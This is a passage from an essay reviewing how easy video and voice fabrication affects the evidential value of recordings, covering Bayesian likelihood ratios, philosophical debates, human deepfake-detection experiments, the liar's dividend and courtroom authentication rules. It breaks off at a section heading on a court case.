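A genuine video file is the same as it would have been in 2010, but a viewer who can judge it only by its appearance now has to allow for fakes that look the same. Harris points out that the loss of evidence depends on who is looking. When king snakes that look like coral snakes move into an area, a specialist who can tell the two species apart can still identify a coral snake as reliably as before. But if no inspection of a file could distinguish a fake from a genuine recording, a video specialist would be no better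 placed than anyone else.

### How far a video should change someone's mind

Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, makes the loss measurable. It gives the probability that the event happened once a viewer knows that the video exists:

P(S | R) = P(R | S) × P(S) / P(R)

The same rule gives the probability that the event didn't happen:

P(not-S | R) = P(R | not-S) × P(not-S) / P(R)

Dividing the upper line by the lower removes P(R), the overall probability that such a video exists, which would be hard to estimate:

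P(S | R) / P(not-S | R) = [P(R | S) / P(R | not-S)] × [P(S) / P(not-S)]

The fraction in the first pair of brackets is the likelihood ratio. It compares the same two probabilities as Fallis's definition. The other fractions are odds, so the rule comes down to this:

odds after seeing the video = likelihood ratio × odds before.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a viewer gives even odds to a rumor that a mayor struck a protester outside the town hall. There were phones all round the square, so the chance of a convincing video is 0.6 if he did it. If he didn't, a lookalike or a misleading cut might still produce one, but while fabrication is difficult the chance is only 0.001. The likelihood ratio is 0.6 ÷ 0.001 = 600, so the video raises her odds to 600 to 1, or a probability of 99.8%. Now suppose that fabrication is easy and the mayor has enough enemies that the chance of a convincing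 video if he didn't do it rises to 0.2. The likelihood ratio falls to 0.6 ÷ 0.2 = 3, and the same video raises her probability only to 75%.

Someone who knows the mayor as a mild man might put the chance that he struck the blow at 5% before seeing the video. The video would raise that to 96.9% if the ratio were 600, but only to 13.6% if it were 3. In the second case, the viewer would still think the blow probably never happened, even after watching a convincing video of it. At that ratio, out of 1,000 such rumours, 50 are true and produce 30 videos, while 950 are false and produce 190, so only 30 of the 220 videos show something that happened.

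A rate of 0.2 is extreme, since one false rumour in five would come with a convincing video. But much lower rates still make a video far less convincing when the accusation is improbable to begin with. *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves* (Atencia-Linares and Artiga, 2022) illustrates Fallis's argument with a video of a politician committing a crime. The probability that the video is true falls from 0.9 before deepfakes to 0.5 afterwards. The odds therefore fall from 9:1 to 1:1, so the likelihood ratio must have fallen ninefold. The mayor's case would show the same fall for a viewer who initially gave the accusation a probability of about 1.5%, if the chance of a false rumour coming with a convincing video rose from 0.001 to 0.009. A video that would once have nearly convinced her would now leave her undecided, even though fewer than one false rumour in a hundred would come with one.

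If the ratio fell to 1, the video would make no difference to what anyone should believe. Fallis described a less extreme limit in Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019), where he expected videos to prove no more than drawings do in a world where fakes are cheap and easy to make.

People also draw conclusions when no video turns up, as Trump's campaign did when it defended Corey Lewandowski. If the mayor struck the protester, the chance that no video appears is 0.4. If he didn't, the chance is 0.999 when fakes are rare and 0.8 when they are common. As fakes become common, the likelihood ratio for a missing video therefore moves from about 0.4 to 0.5, closer to 1, so people learn less from a missing video too. A viewer who began at even odds would lower the probability that the mayor struck the protester to 28.6% when fakes are rare, but only to 33.3% when they are common.

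A missing video has lost much less of its value as evidence than a video has. A video used to double the odds that the blow happened a little over nine times (a ratio of 600) and now doubles them about one and a half times (a ratio of 3). A missing video used to halve the odds about 1.3 times and now halves them once. Even this smaller loss assumes that the chance of a video stays at 0.6 if the blow really happened. People might fabricate videos of real events as readily as of invented ones, for instance because nobody filmed an assault and the victim wants to be believed. The ratio for a missing video would then stay at 0.4.

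### Harder to answer than Descartes's demon

Diamantis and colleagues consider an extreme case in which undetectable fakes are free and plentiful, and the people presenting the videos are opponents in a trial, with strong reasons to cheat. They argue that doubt about digital media would then be harder to answer, in some respects, than the famous doubt René Descartes raised in 1641. Descartes imagined a powerful demon that deceived him about the sky, the earth and his own hands, and asked what he could still know. Modern philosophers have several replies to him, but Diamantis and colleagues argue that none of the standard ones works against undetectable fakes.

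According to one reply, people are entitled to believe what they seem to see unless they have a specific reason for doubt. A deceiving demon is conceivable, but nobody has evidence of one, so the mere possibility isn't such a reason. People do have plenty of evidence that fakes exist. Much of it comes from digital media, so anyone who trusts that evidence gains a reason to distrust digital media.

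Other philosophers answer Descartes by arguing that a real world best explains people's experience. Stop signs look red every day to nearly everyone, and drivers who obey them live longer. Explaining why a demon kept all this up would take a very convoluted story. This argument gives less support to trusting a video in court, because a litigant might forge one simply to win money.

A further reply relies on safety. A belief is safe if the person couldn't easily have come to hold it without its being true. Diamantis and colleagues imagine Tina, who is at a rave with plenty of hallucinogens around and believes her favourite band is playing. She might easily have taken something and mistaken a second-rate cover band for it, so her belief is unsafe, and she doesn't know her favourite band is playing even if it is. A world run by a demon would be very different from the one people think they live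 in, so the possibility of such a world doesn't make their ordinary beliefs unsafe. But a world in which a particular video is fake might differ from the actual one only because somebody spent ten minutes at a computer, so a belief based on that video may be unsafe.

Diamantis and colleagues add the problem that fakes, unlike the demon's illusions, can contradict each other. The demon would fool anyone because his illusions are consistent, but a jury might watch two equally convincing, contradictory videos of the same moment and know only that at least one is false.

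These arguments show that the usual replies to Descartes don't carry over to video, but not that fakes leave people knowing less than the demon would. The demon corrupts every means of checking, while somebody who doubts a video of the mayor can still talk to people who were in the square. In *Why deepfakes pose less of a threat than many predict*, Harris compares today's viewers with a man in a thought experiment by the philosopher Barry Stroud, who wakes up locked in a room full of televisions and can't find out whether the pictures match anything outside. Harris concedes that viewers can't personally check most footage of distant events either, and that AI could produce any number of videos that agree with each other. But viewers can check some videos, and they can learn which sources to trust. Descartes argued that his perceptions were mostly accurate because a perfect God would not deceive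 him, and Harris gives trusted sources a similar role in vouching for video.

Diamantis and colleagues find this promising but don't think it would work in a trial, where no source has the court's approval and there is little trust. They add that a television station can rely on what its own reporters film but still has to judge everything that strangers send in. They propose instead to draw on the courts' long experience with lying witnesses.

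### What safety leaves out

Safety is also an awkward measure of how fakes affect knowledge. Matthews (2023), in *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Knowledge from Videos*, tests it on two cases from Cavedon-Taylor. In the first, a hacker adds false tumours to every hospital scan in a batch except one. Derek, a radiologist, happens to pick up the untouched scan and correctly concludes that the patient has no tumour. It seems wrong to say he knows this, since almost any other scan would have fooled him. In the second case, only one scan in the batch is fake, and Derek looks at a genuine one. Here he surely does know. But he could easily have picked up the fake, so Matthews argues that Duncan Pritchard's well-known safety-based theory wrongly treats the two cases alike.

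Matthews argues that requiring only that the belief be very unlikely to be false would defeat the purpose of Pritchard's condition, which is designed to handle lotteries. Someone with one ticket among millions is almost certain to lose, but many philosophers deny that she knows she has lost before she hears the result, because so little would have to be different for her to have won.

A viewer can therefore have strong evidence that something happened without knowing, in this sense, that it did. Cardiff University's *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Problems of Safe Belief* raises the prospect that people may soon lose any claim to know what they watch online. Even then, their evidence might still be strong. Suppose the mayor's opponents had been about to release a fake and dropped the plan when a genuine video appeared. A viewer's belief in the genuine video would be unsafe by most accounts, although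 the odds might still be hundreds to one in its favour. Someone deciding how to vote, or whether to call the police, needs to know those odds.

### Which fakes count against this video?

The odds that a recorded event happened depend heavily on the false-positive rate, the chance that a convincing video would exist if the event had never happened. Diamantis and colleagues get a high rate by assuming that fakes are free and plentiful and that the parties want to cheat. Their result doesn't show that the rate is high for all video.

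Harris argues that only relevant fakes weaken a recording as evidence. When he wrote, the great majority of deepfakes were pornographic, and he thought their number did little to reduce the evidence from a video of a politician giving a speech. Similarly, the lies people tell at a used-car dealership are a reason to doubt what a salesman says about the cars, but not what he says about unrelated matters. The fakes also have to convince the person watching. Sorell (2022) argues in *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections* that technical quality alone does not decide whether people believe a fake.

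It is less clear whether fakes must already exist to weaken a recording as evidence. Harris argues that the effect depends on how likely relevant fakes are to exist, and the false-positive rate measures much the same thing. He thinks that counting only existing fakes is too generous to viewers. If a currency were very easy to counterfeit, a banknote's appearance would be poor evidence that it was genuine, even if nobody had yet printed a false one. He also rejects the view that the mere ability to make fakes is enough, since anyone can lie and people still learn things from each other. A video of a politician uttering a slur also deserves much more suspicion than one of a politician uttering a platitude, although both are equally easy to fabricate.

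Harris admits that he has no general rule for deciding which fakes are relevant, and this is a real gap. The mayor's critics might cite the rate of fakes among anonymous clips of politicians at election time, while the protester's friends might cite the rate among street videos in general. Both rates could be accurate. A viewer does better to ask how this video would have reached her if it were false. Someone would have had to want it to exist and be able to make it, and it would have had to get past whoever passed it on. Once fabrication is easy, the rate of fakes depends mostly on motive and on the checks between the maker and the viewer.

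Suppose the video of the mayor comes from a broadcaster whose checks let through 90% of genuine videos and 5% of fakes. Even if fakes are as common as before, the likelihood ratio for a video it shows is (0.6 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.05) = 54. A viewer who began at 5% would reach 74%, compared with 13.6% for a video whose source she knows nothing about. A broadcaster that let through half of all fakes would raise her confidence much less. These numbers are also invented.

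A politician is unlikely to utter a slur in public, so the prior odds are low, and many people would like a video of one, so the false-positive rate is high. Politicians are likely to utter platitudes, and hardly anyone would bother to fake a video of one. The possibility of fabrication therefore most weakens the evidence from videos of surprising and discreditable acts. These include the videos Rini had in mind when she described how recordings correct false testimony.

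Nobody has a reason to fake most footage. If a woman films hail denting the cars in her street and sends the clip to her sister, it is about as good evidence as it would have been twenty years ago. Atencia-Linares and Artiga argue that photographs stay reliable partly because the people who share them and the people who look at them often both want them to be accurate, which they call common interest. Their examples include family albums and Airbnb listings, though a landlord may want to hide a property's faults from guests. They also relied on the difficulty of faking, which gives much less protection now than it did in 2022, when a convincing deepfake still took a graphics processor, editing and dubbing skills, considerable time and plenty of footage.

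A motive to fabricate can also appear later. If the woman claims on her insurance for a dented bonnet, the company must consider whether she made the clip to support the claim. It can largely rule this out if her sister received the clip on the afternoon of the storm. An old video of a politician may be more credible than a new one if it was already public years before he had serious opponents.

### Would fakes defeat themselves?

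If fakes became common enough, people might stop believing videos, and then nobody could deceive them with one. Cavedon-Taylor finds versions of this argument in several recent papers. Atencia-Linares and Artiga develop it by analogy with snakes. Harmless snakes that share the bands of venomous ones benefit only while predators avoid banded snakes. If the mimics became too numerous, predators would have no reason to keep away, and both kinds would lose their protection. People who make fakes likewise need most videos to be honest. Cavedon-Taylor thinks the argument implies that the best defence might be to let fakes spread until nobody takes them seriously.

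His first objection, which he takes from Harris, is that a fake can do harm without persuading anyone. The pornographic deepfakes of Taylor Swift that spread online in early 2024 were so extreme that few viewers can have taken them for real, but they still linked her with the acts in viewers' minds. His second objection compares fakes with trolling, or posting to provoke people. Trolling became routine but didn't go away, and some of it got worse, though someone in the early days of the internet might have predicted that it would lose its effect as it became familiar. Trolls now go in for "swatting", or falsely reporting a serious crime so that armed police go to somebody's home.

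Swatting is a better example than trolling in general, because it works only if the police take the call seriously. They know that some calls are hoaxes, but people could die if they ignore a real one. Atencia-Linares and Artiga describe the same pattern among pollinators, which can benefit from continuing to visit flowers even when most are fakes without pollen, as long as a wasted visit does little harm and missing a real flower does a lot. Similarly, a father who hears his daughter's voice on the phone begging for help may know that criminals can clone voices and think the call is probably a fraud, and still be unwilling to hang up. Fakes of this kind can go on working long after people have stopped trusting recordings.

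Not all fakers need people to trust video. A politician who fears a genuine recording benefits from general disbelief, because it makes the recording easier to dismiss as fake, an advantage known as the liar's dividend. Cavedon-Taylor, summarising Fallis, notes that some people circulate fakes to spread doubt about what reputable news agencies report. They succeed if the public stops believing any video. Everyone else would be worse off, because fakes would lose their power only by reducing the likelihood ratio of genuine videos to about 1, which would leave those videos with almost no value as evidence.

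The argument is more convincing where the harm depends on belief and nobody benefits from general doubt. A swindler who sells a worthless investment with a fake celebrity endorsement needs customers who believe such endorsements. If customers stopped believing these endorsements, he would need another trick, and they would lose little by ignoring celebrities' financial advice.

In *Deepfakes and Democracy*, Cavedon-Taylor (2025) sees no evidence that deepfakes have changed the result of an election, although he thinks they are already realistic enough to do so. In 2023, for example, Ron DeSantis's campaign for the Republican presidential nomination used fabricated pictures of Trump embracing Anthony Fauci, a public health official whom many Republican voters disliked. DeSantis withdrew about half a year later and endorsed Trump. Cavedon-Taylor's explanation is that politics in many democracies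 is already so full of spin and lies that voters expect politicians to mislead them, and one more falsehood makes little difference.

More truthful politics would then give fakes more power. If voters could normally rely on what they saw and heard during a campaign, a fabricated video would be more likely to change their votes. Cavedon-Taylor calls this a catch-22. He considers it one reason against reforms that would make politics more truthful, and leaves open whether other reasons outweigh it.

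The lack of election upsets is weaker evidence than he suggests. DeSantis might well have lost to Trump whatever his advertisements contained, and a fake that swayed one voter in a hundred would be almost impossible to detect in the result. He also doesn't consider how reform might affect the supply of fakes. If politics were more truthful, a campaign caught using one would probably be punished more severely, as photographers were once their newspapers stopped tolerating manipulation. But the threat of punishment would deter only people who could be identified and had a reputation to lose. Anonymous fabricators would escape it, and their audiences would be more inclined to believe them.

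## Has easy fabrication changed what people believe?

Easy fabrication gives people reasons to believe recordings less, but experiments are needed to find out whether they do. Four predictions need separate evidence: people may believe fakes, they may come to distrust genuine recordings, accused people may benefit from calling genuine recordings fake, and speakers may become less truthful. Researchers have tested the first prediction many times and the second and third much less often. The fourth matters most to Rini's argument because she thinks recordings did more good by keeping speakers honest than by exposing liars.

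### Telling fake from genuine

*Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) pooled 56 papers with 86,155 participants. On average, people judged 55.5% of items correctly, where guessing would give 50%. The margin of error ran from 48.9% to 62.1%, so this result doesn't establish that people did better than chance. They scored 57.3% on video and 62.1% on audio, with even wider margins of error. The review stopped collecting papers in October 2024, so most of the fakes in it are now old.

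*Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested newer material on 973 American adults in November 2025. Each participant watched 18 silent clips of everyday scenes, half of them genuine and half generated by Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney. Participants judged 62.5% of the clips correctly, scoring almost the same on AI clips (61.5%) as on genuine ones (63.5%). That is higher than the pooled average, but the clips and the task were different, so it doesn't show that people are getting better at telling real clips from AI ones.

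Better evidence of change comes from a test in which the same people judged older and newer fakes. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) showed silent five-second clips to an estimated 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities. The volunteers identified 74.5% of the fakes in CelebDF++, a collection made by swapping or animating faces, but only 52.6% of those made entirely by one of seven recent generators. Each of these newer clips showed one person speaking to a camera, an interviewer or an audience. The volunteers recognised about 76% of the genuine clips in both sets.

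Detection rates varied widely between generators. Volunteers caught 76.5% of the clips from Grok Imagine 1.0, which had the highest quality rating of the seven on a public leaderboard. They caught only 25.2% of those from LTX 2.3, a free model with a much lower rating, when it started from the first frame of a genuine video. They also called 24.0% of genuine clips fake, so they could barely tell these silent, five-second LTX clips from real footage. Some detection software did pick up traces of generation in them.

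Cloned voices are no easier to detect. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned the voices of 220 Americans with ElevenLabs. The same service was used for a January 2024 robocall, made by a magician for $150, that imitated President Biden and told New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in the primary. In the experiment, 300 listeners correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices. Another 304 listeners heard pairs of clips and said whether both were the same person. They judged a clone and its original to be the same person about 80% of the time, but rarely confused two real people with similar voices. Longer clips were easier to judge, so listeners might do somewhat better with a call as long as the Biden robocall, which lasted 40 seconds, than with the study's clips, which averaged about five.

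Accuracy at detecting fake voices varies widely. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) reviews earlier work and puts many results between 60% and 80%, but participants who knew a certain professor recognised a clone of the professor's voice only 37% of the time. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) used 16 excerpts from scam calls and found accuracy below chance, partly because listeners often mistook human callers for machines. They listened for hesitations, pauses and emotion, which speech software can increasingly imitate.

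We can turn these scores into the likelihood ratios used earlier. If a viewer judges a clip genuine, the ratio for that verdict is the share of genuine clips that people call genuine, divided by the share of fakes that they call genuine.

| Test | Fakes caught | Genuine clips recognised | Ratio for "it looks genuine" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shykula and colleagues, older face fakes | 74.5% | 75.5% | 3.0 |
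| Shykula and colleagues, recent generators | 52.6% | 76.0% | 1.6 |
| Shykula and colleagues, LTX 2.3 from a genuine frame | 25.2% | 76.0% | 1.0 |
| Xue and colleagues, everyday scenes | 61.5% | 63.5% | 1.6 |
| Barrington and colleagues, cloned voices | 60.8% | 67.4% | 1.7 |

A viewer who began at even odds and thought a clip looked genuine could be 75% sure that it was when the fakes were older, but only about 62% sure when they came from recent generators. A ratio of 1.0 means that her impression is no evidence either way. The tests also withhold the information that would help her most, which is where the clip came from and who vouches for it.

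Most people don't know how good they are at telling genuine clips from AI-generated ones. Xue and colleagues asked participants to predict their scores beforehand. The weakest quarter expected 59% and got 45%, while the strongest quarter expected 64% and got 82%. People who said they knew more about AI scored higher but also overestimated themselves by more. Participants who were surer of their verdicts than their accuracy justified were more willing to share clips they thought were genuine and less willing to share those they thought were AI-generated. The study found only a correlation, so overconfidence may not be what affects sharing.

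Feedback, help from software and similar aids improve accuracy a little, bringing it to 65.1% in the papers that Diel and colleagues pooled. In *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026) found 62.2% accuracy in experiments that tried to improve people's judgement of faces, but they warn against reading much practical value into that figure.

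### Believing what a fake shows

A viewer can fail to spot a fake without believing that the event happened. For example, they may take a clip of a politician for genuine footage but suspect that an editor cut it misleadingly. To find out whether fakes do harm, researchers therefore have to ask viewers about the event or the person shown.

*Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (Dan, 2025) tested the effect of fake scandals about an innocent politician on 2,085 participants. Fake videos suggesting a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal substantially damaged the politician's reputation and changed how people intended to vote, but text-only fakes did not. Videos made with ordinary editing did as much damage as deepfakes, which suggests that AI matters here mainly because it lets more people make such videos, and make them quickly.

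Still pictures can have a similar effect on non-political stories. In *People are more susceptible to misinformation with realistic AI-synthesized images*, Guo, Zhong and Hu (2025) showed 212 Americans invented headlines about animals, accidents and natural disasters, paired with AI images. Participants believed a false headline more when they rated its picture as realistic and as strong evidence for the story. The same people rated both the headlines and the pictures, so some of the link may reflect a general readiness to believe. Corrections lowered average belief in the false headlines from 4.1 to 2.1 on a scale from 0 to 10, whatever the picture was like.

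A warning given before a video works less well. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) showed Americans a deepfake of a fictional official, John Carter, who seems to admit in a bar that he took a bribe. Participants then rated his guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty), with 0 for "impossible to say". In the first experiment, with 175 people, those warned that the video was a deepfake gave an average rating of 0.87. A comparison group, who saw a version in which a slot machine drowned out the confession, averaged −0.40. Even participants who said they believed the warning relied on what the video showed.

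This is a little hard to interpret, because Carter doesn't exist. Participants may have treated the video as part of a story in which they had to decide something, and Clark and Lewandowsky accept that they can't rule this out. A voter who learns that a clip of her real mayor is fake has other information by which to judge the mayor. But the result is a problem for laws such as the European Union's AI Act, which relies on labels to let people disregard fabricated video.

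Elections have so far shown little of this harm. Cavedon-Taylor cites an analysis concluding that deepfakes aimed at voters in ten countries during 2023 had little effect on the results. But fakes have succeeded in fraud. In 2019 an employee of a British energy company sent $243,000 to criminals who had imitated his chief executive's voice on the telephone. Fraud is easier because it requires convincing only one person for a short time, whereas a campaign has to convince thousands of voters and keep them convinced while its opponents respond.

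### Doubting what is genuine

In *The Generative AI Paradox*, Ferrara (2026) predicts that as synthetic media spread, societies "may rationally discount digital evidence altogether". This is Rini's general distrust on a larger scale. Ferrara bases the prediction on how cheap fabrication has become and on cases of fraud and election interference, but he does not measure the distrust itself.

Detection tests give some indication, because they also record how often people reject genuine items as fake. Participants rejected about a quarter of the genuine clips shown by Shykula and colleagues, a third of the real voices played by Barrington and colleagues and 37% of the genuine clips shown by Xue and colleagues. The 87 participants tested by Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, often mistook footage of natural environments for AI. But all of these participants were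 told to look for fakes. *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?* (2026), which tracked the eyes of 40 viewers, found that where they looked depended more on whether they thought a video was AI-made than on whether it was. It suggests that just knowing a video might be AI-made can turn passive watching into an active search. The error rates in the detection tests are therefore weak evidence of how much people doubt recordings when nobody has prompted them.

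Experiments that change what people see beforehand test the prediction more directly. In an early experiment, published in 2020, Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick showed people a deepfake of Barack Obama, which left viewers uncertain more often than it misled them. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, a review of such experiments, lists theirs as evidence that deepfakes promote mistrust in news and social media. In *Seeing Is Not Believing*, Wolf, Samaradivakara and colleagues (2026) used current video and divided 100 participants into two groups. One group watched clearly labelled AI videos and the other watched genuine ones, and then both watched genuine ones. Even with the labels, those who had started with AI videos doubted the later genuine videos more and were less confident in their own judgement. The study measured doubt within a single session, and such doubt may wear off.

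Warnings can have the same side effect. In a second experiment with 275 people, Clark and Lewandowsky gave some participants a general reminder that deepfakes exist, without mentioning the video they were about to see. Among participants who watched the genuine version of John Carter's confession, average belief in his guilt was 1.49 with the reminder and 2.18 without it. The difference is moderately large, at 0.6 of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely answers spread), but each group had only 39 people. The reminder didn't make participants more likely to call the genuine video a deepfake, so they seem to have given it less weight without deciding that anything was wrong with it.

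The same reminder lowered belief in the deepfake version from 2.14 to 0.73, about twice as much as it lowered belief in the genuine video. On balance it therefore helped people tell the two apart, presumably because it made them look harder at a face swap with visible flaws. If viewers saw no difference between the two videos, a reminder would lower belief in both by the same amount and wouldn't help them tell which was fake.

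People also don't automatically stop believing a genuine video when told it is fake. In Clark and Lewandowsky's third experiment, with 223 people in Britain, a fictional vegan influencer confessed to eating meat. The researchers falsely told some of those who saw the genuine version that it was a deepfake. Their belief in the confession averaged 1.56, compared with 2.00 among those who weren't given the false warning, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They were hardly more inclined than the others to think the video was fake.

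Outside the laboratory, suspicion may have little to do with how a recording looks or sounds. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examined comments on a recording from Sudan's civil war that investigators had found to be AI-generated. Most people distrusted the posts that carried it, but only 10.3% of the comments mentioned AI, while 37% expressed distrust of the source and 15.1% support for the man in the recording. People who reject a fake because they dislike whoever posted it would reject a genuine recording for the same reason.

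Together, these experiments make it likely that seeing fakes and hearing about them lower people's belief in genuine video for a while. They don't show that belief is declining from year to year. To test for a decline, researchers would have to show the same genuine clips to comparable groups every year, without mentioning fakes, and ask viewers what happened in the clips.

### Crying fake

Accused people were already questioning whether evidence was real before convincing deepfakes were common. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) describes how Jim Fouts, an American mayor, dismissed recordings of himself making derogatory remarks about women and Black people as "phony, engineered tapes" in 2017, although experts had confirmed them. In the same year Alfonso Dastis, Spain's foreign minister, was asked about police violence in Catalonia and said he had seen fake photographs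 dating from 2012. He used these to ask for patience about all the pictures, without saying that any particular picture of the police was false.

To test whether the defence works, Schiff and colleagues ran five experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant either read about or watched a video of a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two from each party, had said something offensive or embarrassing. In most of the experiments, the politician then either said nothing or claimed that the story was false. Politicians who denied the story either stressed that nobody can tell what is true any more or blamed political opponents. Participants said whether they would support, defend, vote for or donate to the politician.

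In the two experiments that compared text with video, calling a written report fake raised a politician's support by 0.15 to 0.24 of a standard deviation. In the first experiment, 44% of readers refused to support the politician when he stayed silent, compared with 32% to 34% when he called the report fake. Opposition softened even among supporters of the other party. When the report was a video, three of the four comparisons showed no reliable gain. The exception was in November 2022, just after the midterm elections, when blaming opponents raised support by 0.14 of a standard deviation.

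So people still held politicians accountable for what they saw on video, at least in those years. The result supports Rini's view that recordings had a special authority and counts against the idea that they had already lost it. But the experiments ended before most people could make a fake video. The defence began to work a little, possibly because the election was heated or because more participants had heard of deepfakes. The share who had never heard of them fell from 22% to 8% between the first and last comparisons. The wording also favoured the defence against text, since a politician accused in writing only had to deny the story, whereas one caught on video had to allege that somebody had fabricated it.

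It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from mentioning fakery. In another of the experiments, a text-only one with 2,996 people, Schiff and colleagues compared the claim of fakery with an apology and with a plain denial. The claim did better than the apology by 0.10 of a standard deviation, but not reliably better than the denial. Some of the gain may therefore come from denial itself, which politicians used long before deepfakes.

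*Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026) retested the defence on genuine video in early 2024, with a very different result. The researchers showed 182 people in Germany, most of them students, a clip of either the Republican speaker of the Texas House of Representatives or a Democratic state representative from Connecticut. Both politicians speak with a slur, and participants were asked to imagine seeing the clip online with the claim that the politician was drunk. They then read an invented statement in which the politician either apologised or called the video a deepfake. Participants who read the deepfake claim rated the politician's leadership about one standard deviation higher than those who read the apology. On a seven-point scale, the Texas speaker scored 4.39 after the deepfake claim and 2.97 after the apology.

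Most of that gap probably reflects the harm done by apologising. A politician who apologises for being drunk at work has confirmed it, and Grohmann and colleagues had no group in which the politician said nothing. Their analysis supports this reading, because although claiming the video was fake made people more likely to think it was manipulated, that change accounted for only about a sixth of the difference in leadership ratings. The study therefore doesn't overturn the earlier result on video, which compared claiming fakery with staying silent, but it does make that result less reassuring. Grohmann and colleagues point out that half the videos in the American experiments were somewhat familiar to participants, who may have trusted them for that reason, whereas the clips in Germany were new to most viewers.

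Even after the speaker had apologised and admitted to what his video showed, participants gave it an average rating of 4.09 on a scale where 1 meant "not technically manipulated", 4 meant "undecided" and 7 meant "technically manipulated". The average viewer was still unsure whether it was real. The researchers had just given participants a definition of deepfakes, which may have prompted some of this doubt. But if viewers are this unsure of genuine footage that nobody disputes, a politician who does dispute it can more easily cast doubt on it.

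If audiences believed video even when the accused person denied it, fake videos would harm innocent people. Schiff and colleagues note that politicians who truthfully call a video a deepfake may also get no benefit, or "truth-teller's dividend", from doing so. In Dan's experiment, fake video damaged a politician who had done nothing wrong. A fact check by journalists, whose credibility doesn't depend on the accused person's honesty, reduced the damage.

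### Do speakers lie more?

These experiments all study audiences, so they do not measure whether speakers have become less truthful. Rini's passive regulation affects people who are about to speak, and they can only guess whether others would believe a recording. In 2021 and 2022, politicians gained little by claiming that a video was fake, yet Schiff and colleagues observe that public figures had been making such claims more and more, presumably because they expected them to work. Speakers may start lying before audiences stop believing recordings if they overestimate this defence, or stay honest long afterwards if they have never thought about deepfakes.

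Politicians are also a poor group to study for this change. If they already mislead voters as much as Cavedon-Taylor says, recordings may do little to keep them honest, so making recordings less trustworthy may have little effect on them. Ordinary witnesses would be a better test.

In one possible experiment, two strangers negotiate over a sum of money in a room, and one of them makes a promise. Afterwards, that person describes the promise to a third participant, who decides how to divide the money. The speaker can earn more by lying. The researchers record every session with everyone's consent, so they know what was promised. They tell half the speakers that the third participant may see the recording, and the other half that she won't. They also tell some speakers in each half that either negotiator can submit a convincing AI-made video of the session, and that the third participant knows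 this.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40% of speakers lie when no recording can come out, 20% lie when one can and fakes are impossible, and 35% lie when one can but fakes are possible. The possibility of a recording then halves the rate of lying, and the possibility of fakes removes three quarters of that benefit. Detecting a change of this size would take about 300 speakers in each of the four groups, or 1,200 in all, which is fewer than Dan recruited.

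Researchers could also look for the change outside the laboratory. Some statements, such as what a company paid for a building, can be checked against documents. For others, such as what a manager said to staff in a corridor, a recording is often the only check. If Rini is right, people should have become less accurate about the second kind relative to the first since fabrication became easy. This would be difficult to test because researchers would need reliable records of enough such conversations.

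The laboratory version would also test Rini's assumption that the risk of being recorded used to keep speakers honest. If speakers lied just as often when a recording that nobody could fake might come out as when there was no recording, then recordings never did much to discourage lying, and easy fabrication has little of that effect to weaken.

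## How do courts decide when a recording is disputed?

When one side in a trial offers a video and the other side calls it fake, a judge has to decide whether the jury may watch it. In American courts, the side offering the video must authenticate it, which means presenting enough evidence to support a finding that the video is what they say it is. The judge doesn't have to be convinced herself. If she thinks there is a 40% chance that the video is genuine, but that reasonable jurors could put the chance above 50%, the video passes this test. The other side can then challenge it in front of the jurors, who may give it no weight.

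### Pictures as testimony and as silent witnesses

*Deepfakes, Photographs, and Trust in Evidence* (Cheng, 2026) describes two theories of how a photograph can pass this test. Under the older theory, called pictorial testimony, a witness tells the court that the photograph fairly and accurately shows what she is describing. The photograph then illustrates her testimony, as a diagram would, and has no value as evidence without it. In 1904 John Henry Wigmore wrote in his treatise on evidence that such a picture was nothing "except so far as it has a human being's credit to support it".

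Cheng takes his explanation of this odd theory from the legal scholar Jennifer Mnookin. Judges worried that very accurate photographs would take over the jury's job, and they were reluctant to accept any evidence that seemed to prove itself without a witness. They could also extend their existing framework for diagrams to photographs. Cheng thinks the theory "got things exactly backwards", because outside court people believed a witness when a photograph backed her up.

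Surveillance cameras often record events that nobody saw, so courts could no longer require an eyewitness to vouch for every recording. They developed the "silent witness" theory, which lets a recording count as evidence in its own right if someone shows that a reliable process produced it.

Under the pictorial testimony theory, a recording is worth no more than the word of whoever presents it, which is how Rini fears everyone will soon treat recordings. The silent witness theory is closer to Abell's view that a photograph owes its value to a standard machine. But a court still learns about the machine from a witness, such as a shop employee who maintains the cameras and can explain how police got their copy. Jurors therefore rely on someone's word under both theories, though under the silent witness theory that person talks about equipment and may have no stake in the case.

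Both theories came up in the Iowa Supreme Court's *State of Iowa v. Terence Edward Manning Jr* (2025). After an assault outside a petrol station, a police officer watched the surveillance footage on a screen in the shop while his body camera recorded the screen. Because of a mistake over time stamps, police never obtained the original, so prosecutors offered the body-camera copy. The officer could not authenticate it because he didn't know how many cameras there were, how the system stored footage, or who was zooming in by remote control as he watched.

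The victim's testimony was barely enough to authenticate the video. He first said that the car in it was the wrong one and then that he couldn't remember which car they had used, but he recognised himself being hit and falling. The court accepted this for the footage up to his second fall, after which he remembered nothing. Nobody alleged that the footage was fake.

### *State v. Amyda*

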